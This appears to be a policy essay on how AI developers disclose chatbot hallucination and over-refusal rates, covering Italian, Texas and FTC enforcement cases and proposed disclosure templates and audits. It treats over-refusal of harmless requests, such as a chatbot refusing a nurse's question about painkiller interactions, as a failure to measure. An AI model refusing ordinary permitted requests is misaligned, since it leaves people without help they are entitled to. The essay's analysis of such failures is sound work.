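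Mistral had argued in its defence that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate. This has some force, because a person who already expects mistakes learns little from a line saying the system makes them. But someone can know that chatbots make mistakes and still think it happens only once a month. Mistral also had a help page on the subject and showed users its terms in a pop-up when they first opened Le Chat. AGCM (2026) did not rule on the argument about common knowledge, because it again closed the case without deciding whether Mistral had broken the law.

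Mistral writes in its new terms that output may "occasionally" be imprecise and that users shouldn't treat it as their only source of truth. OpenAI's wording is very similar. AGCM approved the text without asking what "occasionally" meant, so Mistral could keep the word whether Le Chat got one answer in ten wrong or one in a thousand.

AGCM also seems to have read the warning in Mistral's mobile app generously. The web version includes an instruction to check the answers, but the app version, which Mistral shortened to fit a small screen, reads "Possible errors in the answers. Find out more." AGCM nonetheless wrote that the warning gave a clear invitation to verify the answers on both the web and the app. The missing instruction matters because AGCM had liked, among other things, the instruction to "always" verify in DeepSeek's new banner.

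Nova AI gives access to several companies' chatbots through one interface. When the investigation began, the service had no warning about hallucinations, according to BDK Advokati. The case also covered how Nova AI described its models. Users couldn't easily find out which ones they would get, because the company sometimes mentioned only ChatGPT and Gemini and at other times added Claude and DeepSeek. It also didn't tell subscribers which versions they were paying for. A customer who doesn't know the version can't look up its error rates, even if the original developer has published them. Nova AI has agreed to describe each chatbot in more detail and to make clear that it doesn't combine or process their answers.

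The Italian cases did improve the warnings, which Italian speakers can now read and which mention errors. ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026) treats AGCM's attention to how companies communicate the risk as the main lesson, and AGCM did look at details such as font size, colour and the placement of links. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* notes that the DeepSeek decision doesn't bind other developers but clearly shows them what AGCM expects.

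The remedy doesn't fit AGCM's own reasoning very well, though. AGCM had called the risk of hallucinations essential to a consumer's choice between DeepSeek and its competitors. DeepSeek and Le Chat now carry almost the same warning, so reading both doesn't help a consumer choose between them. To help with that choice, the companies would have had to publish something that differed between them, such as error rates on the same test. When AGCM accepted the commitments, it wrote that consumers could now decide "if, when and how" to use each service, but it did not mention choosing between services.

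A short warning that a chatbot can make mistakes may not help much with "how" either, since medical students followed ChatGPT's advice about equally often with and without one. DeepSeek's extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers is more promising, because it appears beside the answers where a mistake would be most harmful. But it appears on every answer about those subjects, whether or not the answer is correct, so frequent users may soon stop noticing it.

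AGCM may not have been able to demand more, because it isn't a testing laboratory and companies choose which commitments to offer. Its authority over chatbots is also in dispute. AGCOM refused to give an opinion on the DeepSeek case because it considered the chatbot a kind of search engine, which would put it under the EU's Digital Services Act and therefore under AGCOM. AGCM tested this by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCM concluded that DeepSeek wasn't simply a search engine. AGCOM has reserved the right to act on its own, so DeepSeek could still face demands for different wording.

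### Two companies that advertised a number

The attorney general of Texas challenged a "severe hallucination rate" advertised by Pieces Technologies, which sells generative AI products to hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), Pieces paid no penalty but accepted several obligations for five years. Whenever it uses a metric or benchmark, it must "clearly and conspicuously" disclose what the measurement means and the method behind it.

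Both parts of that duty matter for this claim. "Severe" needs a definition because a company could lower its rate by classifying fewer errors as severe. The method matters because very low rates take a lot of checking to establish. To be 95% confident that its software made fewer than one severe error in 100,000 patient summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries, even if it found no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. A hospital that knew how many summaries the company had checked could tell immediately whether the claim was plausible.

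Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* quotes the release, in which Attorney General Ken Paxton said that companies selling AI for high-risk settings owe the public transparency about "risks, limitations, and appropriate use". The settlement did not resolve whether the advertised rate was true. But under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Section 17.58*, a later breach of such an agreement is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning that it proves the case unless the company can rebut it.

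OpenAI isn't a party to the Texas agreement, but similar terms would require it to explain what it counted as a hallucination and how it calculated the 4.2% figure on its GPT-6 Astra launch page.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, acted against Workado in 2025. Workado sells a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) alleges that the company had trained or adjusted the detector for academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text from AI programs, the detector was right about 53% of the time.

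The 98% figure may therefore have been accurate for some kinds of text, but the FTC objected that Workado had claimed it for every kind without the evidence to support it. A language model developer could easily make the same mistake by measuring an error rate on short factual questions and then advertising the model as accurate to people who use it for contracts.

The FTC should also have defined its own 53% figure, since it demands evidence for percentages. Its announcement of the case gives 53% as the accuracy on "general-purpose content", and an official compares the product to a coin toss. Its longer analysis refers only to "AI-generated text". If the test included no human writing, 53% is the share of AI texts that the detector caught, and it doesn't show how often the detector labelled human writing as AI-generated. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and never mislabelled human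 writing would be right 76.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two. That would still be far below 98%, so the FTC's case doesn't depend on the coin-toss comparison.

The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none on 28 August 2025 (date from Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). Workado's claims about how well its detectors work must not be misleading, and it must have "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. The FTC also requires it to keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and submit compliance reports. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. None of its nine provisions was a fine, but each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

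| | Pieces Technologies | Workado |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A "severe hallucination rate" | More than 98% accuracy |
| Authority's objection | Accuracy of the advertised rate | False, misleading or unsupported for general text |
| Company's duty | Explain each metric and its method | Have evidence before making a claim, and keep it |
| Duration | Five years | 20 years, with exceptions |

The two remedies would work best together, because a company could meet the duty to explain a metric but still have used a poor test, although readers could then see that. A company could also have good evidence on file but advertise a percentage that nobody outside understands.

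### Do such cases discourage companies from publishing rates?

A cautious lawyer could easily conclude from these cases that it is safest not to publish a failure rate. DeepSeek's warning had no number, and the company improved the warning after the investigation without adding one. Pieces and Workado advertised numbers and now have to explain or prove them for years. A number is also easier to challenge than a phrase like Google's "may exhibit", as the FTC showed when it countered Workado's claim of 98% with a test result of 53%.

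Companies also can't be sure how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard of reliable evidence for AI performance is still developing and will probably require information about how the company tested and trained the model. A developer might honestly publish a 2% error rate and later learn that the FTC considers its grader unreliable. Even a company that stands by its figure can be named in an attorney general's press release, as Pieces was.

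The authorities' terms, however, allow both Pieces and Workado to keep publishing percentages. Pieces can advertise its hallucination rate if it explains the figure, and Workado can claim 98% again if it can prove it. Both companies had used their numbers to promote their products. Neither case was brought against a company for publishing an unflattering failure rate with its method. A system card that reports refusals to two decimal places and describes the test prompts does most of what Texas requires of Pieces.

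The FTC's order against Workado covers any claim about how well its detectors work, so "highly accurate" would need evidence just as "98 percent" does. If the FTC applied the same standard to OpenAI, the words "more dependable" on its launch page would need support too. OpenAI presumably has that support, since it published its own test results on the same page.

Vague wording can also mislead people more than a bad number does, because each reader supplies a different number, as patients do with "common" side effects. A chatbot user who reads "occasionally" has even less guidance, since nobody has defined the word for chatbots. The Italian cases show that a regulator can act on this. AGCM could open a case because DeepSeek had left out information consumers needed, without proving that any of the company's statements was false. A company can't defend itself against that charge by publishing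 less.

Enforcement can also help honest companies compete. Chris Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the FTC, said in the Workado case that misleading claims make it harder for "legitimate providers" to reach customers. Suppose two companies sell detectors that are both right 80% of the time, but one advertises 80% and the other 98%. Without enforcement, the honest company loses sales because it tested its product properly, and it will soon stop publishing the result. A case against the company claiming 98% makes it easier for the honest one to keep publishing its accuracy.

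It's unclear whether the Workado order has discouraged developers from publishing error rates. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published percentages since then, but nobody knows which rates companies measured and then withheld. OpenAI tends to advertise a relative improvement and leave the absolute rates in a chart, under a warning. That could reflect careful legal advice, but it could just as easily be ordinary marketing, because a large relative improvement sounds better than any error rate.

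The more serious obstacle is that vague claims are harder to prosecute as deception. To show that "more dependable" misled people, a US regulator might have to find out what they took it to mean, perhaps with a survey, and then test whether the product met that expectation. To challenge the "98 percent" claim, the regulator only had to test the product. As long as that difference remains, regulators with limited staff will tend to pursue companies that give numbers, even if companies that give none mislead more people.

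## What could a disclosure standard require?

Developers have little reason to publish a failure rate as long as a vague phrase carries less legal risk than a number. A disclosure standard could change that by holding every developer to the same requirements. It could require as little as a fixed warning or as much as an audited error rate from real conversations.

### Four possible requirements

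The lightest requirement would be a fixed warning that uses frequency words with defined ranges, as European medicine leaflets do. The line under a chat box might become "Errors in answers about medicine are uncommon (fewer than 1 in 100)". Users would learn roughly how many errors to expect, and the only significant work for developers would be running the test needed to choose the word. But the ranges are wide. On the European scale, Anthropic's over-refusal rates on claude.ai would be "uncommon" for Claude Fable 5.1 (0.34%), Claude Opus 5 (0.47%) and Claude Fable 5 (0.59%), and "common" for Claude Sonnet 5 (1.54%). A developer could also move a model into a better range without improving it. If Anthropic doubled the size of the test by adding easy prompts that Sonnet never refuses, Sonnet's rate would halve to 0.77% and become "uncommon".

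A standard could require developers to define and explain every metric they publish, as Texas required of Pieces Technologies, so that readers know what each figure means. This would take little work, because the developer already knows how it calculated the figure. But a company could avoid the duty by publishing no metrics, and could still call its model "more dependable". Or it could put the explanation deep in a long system card, where few people would look. To prevent both, the standard could extend the duty to any claim of improvement, in words or numbers, and require the explanation on the same page as the claim.

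To compare products, buyers need every developer to report results on the same test. Most of the work would be writing the questions and keeping them secret. If each question took an hour to write and check, a set of 3,000 would take one person about 18 months, and part of the set would need replacing every year. The test would have to count errors and refusals together, or developers could reduce their error rates by making models decline more questions. A developer could still mislead people by running the test at a setting that few customers use, such as maximum reasoning effort with web search, so the standard should require testing at the default settings for free and paying users.

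The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began something similar in July. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that interpret images. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft framework that takes nearly the opposite approach. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it helps organisations build their own tests "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital would learn more from its own test than from a general one, but it couldn't compare the result with anyone else's.

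The most demanding requirement would be for developers to estimate a failure rate from a random sample of production traffic and have an auditor check it. Only this requirement would let users know how often ordinary answers are wrong. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 9,500 responses. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 1,600 hours, or about ten months for one full-time reviewer. Measuring unnecessary refusals would take less work, because software can find refusals and reviewers would only have to judge whether the requests were harmless. If a product refused 2% of requests, and 300 out of 1,000 sampled refusals were unnecessary, the over-refusal rate would be 0.6% of all requests. The refusal count would have to include requests that a classifier blocked or passed to a weaker model.

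An audited error rate for all requests could hide a much higher rate on some subjects, as Anthropic's average for fallbacks could. If the error rate were 6% on medical questions, which made up 5% of requests, and 0.5% on the rest, the overall rate would be under 0.8%. The standard would need to require separate rates for the subjects where errors do the most harm.

Developers already measure production traffic. Anthropic, for example, reported how often Fable 5's safeguards triggered in user sessions, but no outsider checked that figure. AI ethics guidelines often call for ongoing accuracy checks, yet Puhlfürß and colleagues found that model cards seldom describe any.

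### What existing templates ask for

Researchers have proposed several forms that a standard could adopt. One is the EvalCard by Dhar and colleagues, a short form about a single model. It lists the kinds of input and output and the languages that the developer tested. For each ability, the developer names the benchmark and gives the metric, the score and the prompting method, such as whether the prompt included worked examples. The developer gives the same details for safety tests. The form ends with any outside risk assessment, including the assessor's name, and the developer's footnotes.

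The form has no columns for the number of cases, the confidence interval or the grader, so readers could be unable to interpret a failure rate even after a developer completes it. Existing documents also don't contain enough information to complete it. Dhar and colleagues found 13 benchmark scores for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, but no stated metric for any of them and no safety results. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found one safety score, an average of 80.6 over six datasets, which doesn't show how often the model hallucinates.

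Evaluation Cards, despite the similar name, are not forms for developers to fill in. They are web pages that software assembles from results that developers and testers have already published. Reuel and colleagues based them on a review of 52 papers, and organised the information by stage: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. Each page can trace a score from a family of benchmarks down to the exact subset and scoring rule. It also flags four things:

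- whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test
- how many of 28 documentation fields have an entry
- who reported the result
- whether scores differ between setups or testers

A summary view turns these flags into sentences for non-specialists, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Most fields are empty, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation.

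The template in *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, covers a whole product and has three required parts. The "system blueprint" describes the components, the sources of the models and data, and the intended use. The hazard analysis lists known hazards, the probability of each and the safeguards against it. The third part lists the flaws the developer has fixed, each with an identifier modelled on those for software vulnerabilities. Details such as the hosting platform are optional.

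The template's worked example is a health chatbot that gave dangerous advice when people framed their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company adds the hazard to the card as ASH-2025-0142, changes two sets of instructions and publishes a new version. The example doesn't show how often the chatbot gave such advice before or after the fix, so a reader can't tell whether the fix worked. The template also has a section for known issues that the developer can't or won't resolve, where a developer could simply list hallucinations.

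Neither the EvalCard nor the Red Hat template has a field for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A developer could enter an over-refusal test as a safety result on an EvalCard, and Evaluation Cards would treat it like any other benchmark. The Red Hat template is a poor fit because Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a hazard as unexpected behaviour linked to harmful output, and a chatbot that won't tell a nurse which painkillers interact hasn't produced any.

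### What the standards bodies are working on

The official work is mostly about how to run tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, testers following the draft would report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged NIST to consider non-technical readers too, because insurers and regulators increasingly use test results.

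Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the EU, the UK and the US, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance leaves out refusal testing, which it classes with adversarial "red-team" tests. It does discuss refusals as an obstacle to measuring the most a model can do, since testers may need to reword their prompts until the model refuses less. Rewording makes sense for measuring ability, but it removes the failures that an over-refusal rate should count.

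ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Sidhpurwala and colleagues match parts of their template to the standard's clauses on documentation, impact assessment, and verification and validation. A company could use a completed system card as evidence when it applies for certification. The certificate would confirm that the company has a process for testing its models, but a company with a good process can still sell a model that is often wrong.

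In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems on ten subjects, which include accuracy but not refusals. These standards could specify which metrics to report for a given kind of system, which the AI Act leaves open. They won't apply directly to ordinary chatbots. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires reproducible evaluations whose results hold outside the test, but this requirement appears only in the chapter on safety and security, which deals with systemic risks.

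### A minimum disclosure entry

None of these templates fits a single failure rate well, but eight items would cover what readers need. The table applies these items to two published statements: Anthropic's reported over-refusal rate of 0.34% for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, and Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 3.8 Flash "may exhibit" hallucinations.

| Item | Anthropic: over-refusal | Google: hallucinations |
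|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Claude Fable 5.1, final snapshot; near-final claude.ai system prompt; reasoning on; production safeguards off | Gemini 3.8 Flash. **Missing:** settings and tools |
| Definition of failure | The model "declined to engage" with a benign prompt. **Missing:** whether partial answers count | **Missing** |
| Denominator and sampling | Benign prompts on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. **Missing:** how Anthropic chose and weighted them | **Missing** |
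| Grader and its error | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Count and interval | 0.34% ± 0.06 points. **Missing:** number of refusals, number of responses, confidence level | **Missing** |
| Relevance to real use | Test prompts only, without production safeguards. **Missing:** how the rate compares with everyday use | **Missing** |
| Change since the last version | Down from 0.59% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic retested. **Missing:** what changed in the test | **Missing** |
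| Who verified it | **Missing:** any outside check of this result | **Missing** |

"Missing" here means missing from the card's own account of the result. Anthropic refers readers to its Claude Opus 5 card for much of its method, and Google refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) for its evaluation approach and further limitations, so those cards may fill some of the gaps. A disclosure entry should be complete in itself, because a buyer who has to combine two cards can't be sure the older method still applies.

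Anthropic's entry is already useful, and a few more words would fill most of its gaps. For example, Anthropic could print the counts, which were probably about 120 refusals in 36,000 responses, judging by the margin of error. Identifying the grader matters more, because at a rate this low even rare grading mistakes could distort the result.

Google's entry contains only the model's name. Google could fill in more of an entry for refusals, since it publishes the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash and a short description of the test.

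A finished entry doesn't have to be long. This one is for an imaginary model:

> We tested Model X 2.1 with the default settings for free users and all safeguards on. It refused 17 of 5,000 harmless requests (0.34%; 95% interval 0.20% to 0.54%), counting a switch to a weaker model as a refusal. We drew the requests at random from March traffic on sensitive subjects, which makes up 4% of all requests. A language model graded the responses. People rechecked all 17 refusals and 3,000 other responses and found no mistakes. Model X 2.0 refused 25 of the same requests (0.50%). An independent auditor repeated the test.

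### What an auditor could check

An auditor could rerun a hidden test, regrade a sample of real conversations and compare a company's advertising with its results.

To rerun a test, the auditor needs the product that customers use, with the same system prompt and safeguards. The auditor should use ordinary-looking accounts so that the developer can't give it special treatment. But every hidden question then passes through the developer's servers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The auditor would need a contract that bars the developer from training on the questions, and should replace some of them after each round in case the developer uses them anyway.

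To regrade conversations, an auditor needs much more sensitive access. The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete index of requests, because a developer that picked the conversations could leave out the worst ones. Some business customers don't allow the developer to keep their data, so the report should state what share of traffic the sample excludes. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, the auditor has to sample every month.

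People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces. To protect their privacy, the auditor's staff could read the sample on the developer's own computers, under a duty of confidentiality, and take away only the counts. Removing names also helps, but removing too much detail makes answers impossible to grade. For example, nobody can tell whether a suggested dose was right without knowing the patient's age and other medicines. For one of its tests of cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic had a language model grade real traffic and combined the results in a way that preserved users' privacy. This protects users well, but someone still has to check the model's grading.

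The International Network recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. That would also reduce the work of an audit. If the grader flagged 3% of 9,500 responses, people could recheck those 285 and a random sample of the rest. The random sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers recheck 500 unflagged responses and find no errors, up to 0.6% of the unflagged responses could still be wrong. If they recheck 3,000 and find none, the limit falls to 0.1%, and they have still done only about a third of the work of checking every response by hand.

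Field tests can avoid some of the privacy problems because volunteers can consent to researchers reading their conversations. But those volunteers may hold back embarrassing questions they would normally ask, which would make the results less realistic than those from production traffic. NIST combined field tests with laboratory tests and red teaming in a pilot called ARIA.

Comparing advertising with test results requires the developer's record of every test it ran, but no private conversations. The record needs to include every test because a developer can run a test repeatedly and publish only the best result. If a model's true failure rate is 4.2% and the developer tests it on ten fresh sets of 500 questions, the lowest of the ten results would be about 2.8% on average. Developers could also register a test publicly before running it. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a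 registration, and Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Auditors have an incentive to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

### Objections to mandatory rates

Developers will train their models to do well on any test they must all report. Keeping the questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar questions. That does no harm if the test resembles real use, because users benefit from the training too. If the test consists of short trivia questions, developers will put their effort into trivia. The International Network warns that once testers decide to automate grading, they tend to measure whatever a machine can score easily. A common test would therefore need some long answers that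 people grade, which would make it slower and more expensive. A failure rate measured on production traffic is harder to train for, because a developer can only improve it honestly by reducing mistakes in ordinary use.

A more fundamental objection is that a general-purpose product has no single error rate, so a figure like 3.2% would be falsely precise. A developer could give separate rates by subject and publish an interval that shows the uncertainty in its estimates. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST used statistical models to estimate that uncertainty for the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, the report separates accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on the wider range of questions that the test represents.

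The margin of error can be much larger when mistakes cluster by topic. If a model gets 5% wrong on a test with 50 questions on each of 20 topics, the margin is about 1.4 points, assuming the mistakes are independent. But a model that gets one tax question wrong is more likely to get others wrong too. With moderate clustering (a correlation of 0.1 between questions on the same topic), the margin for topics like these grows to about 3.3 points. A developer that published "5%, give or take 3 points" would show readers how imprecise the figure is.

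Lawyers will worry that a published failure rate proves the company knew about the errors. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret documented risks as negligence, but reply that open-source software became safer because outsiders could inspect it. That is a good answer to the concern that disclosure helps attackers, but it doesn't address the risk of being sued. In the Walters case, at least, OpenAI's warnings about errors helped its defence. Legislators could also provide that a rate published under the standard is not in itself evidence of negligence, while keeping penalties for publishing false rates. Mandatory disclosure is also less damaging to a company than voluntary disclosure, because every competitor has to publish the same kind of figure.

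Audits are a heavier burden for small developers, since a 1,600-hour audit costs about the same whether the product has a billion users or ten thousand. Dhar and colleagues want reports that are easy to write and don't force developers to run expensive tests. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose generating system cards automatically when a developer builds the product. Automation can fill in the version number and settings, but someone still has to measure the failure rate.

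Introducing the requirements in steps would be fairer. Any company can explain the figures it advertises. A public body could run the common test for small developers at little or no charge, and a company that builds on another developer's model without changing it could cite that developer's rates. Only products with many millions of users would need audited production rates. High-stakes products should face the stricter rules sooner, even if they have few users, because a medical chatbot with 5,000 users can do more harm than a popular tool for writing birthday cards.

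The last objection is that people will mistake a complete form for a good model. A developer could fill in all eight items for a test that hardly any model fails, and a buyer might prefer that developer to a competitor that left one item blank but used a much harder and more relevant test. Reuel and colleagues recognise this danger. Their completeness score measures how much documentation exists, not how rigorous the test was, and they give no grades or pass marks. A regulator could likewise refuse to publish a ranking based on the number of items completed.

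The entry itself also offers some protection, because a developer that used an easy test would have to describe the test cases and how they relate to real use. Dhar and colleagues would add a public form for challenging claims, a named team that has to respond, and published deadlines for its decisions. An outside expert could then demand a correction if a "medical" test consisted of questions about vitamins.
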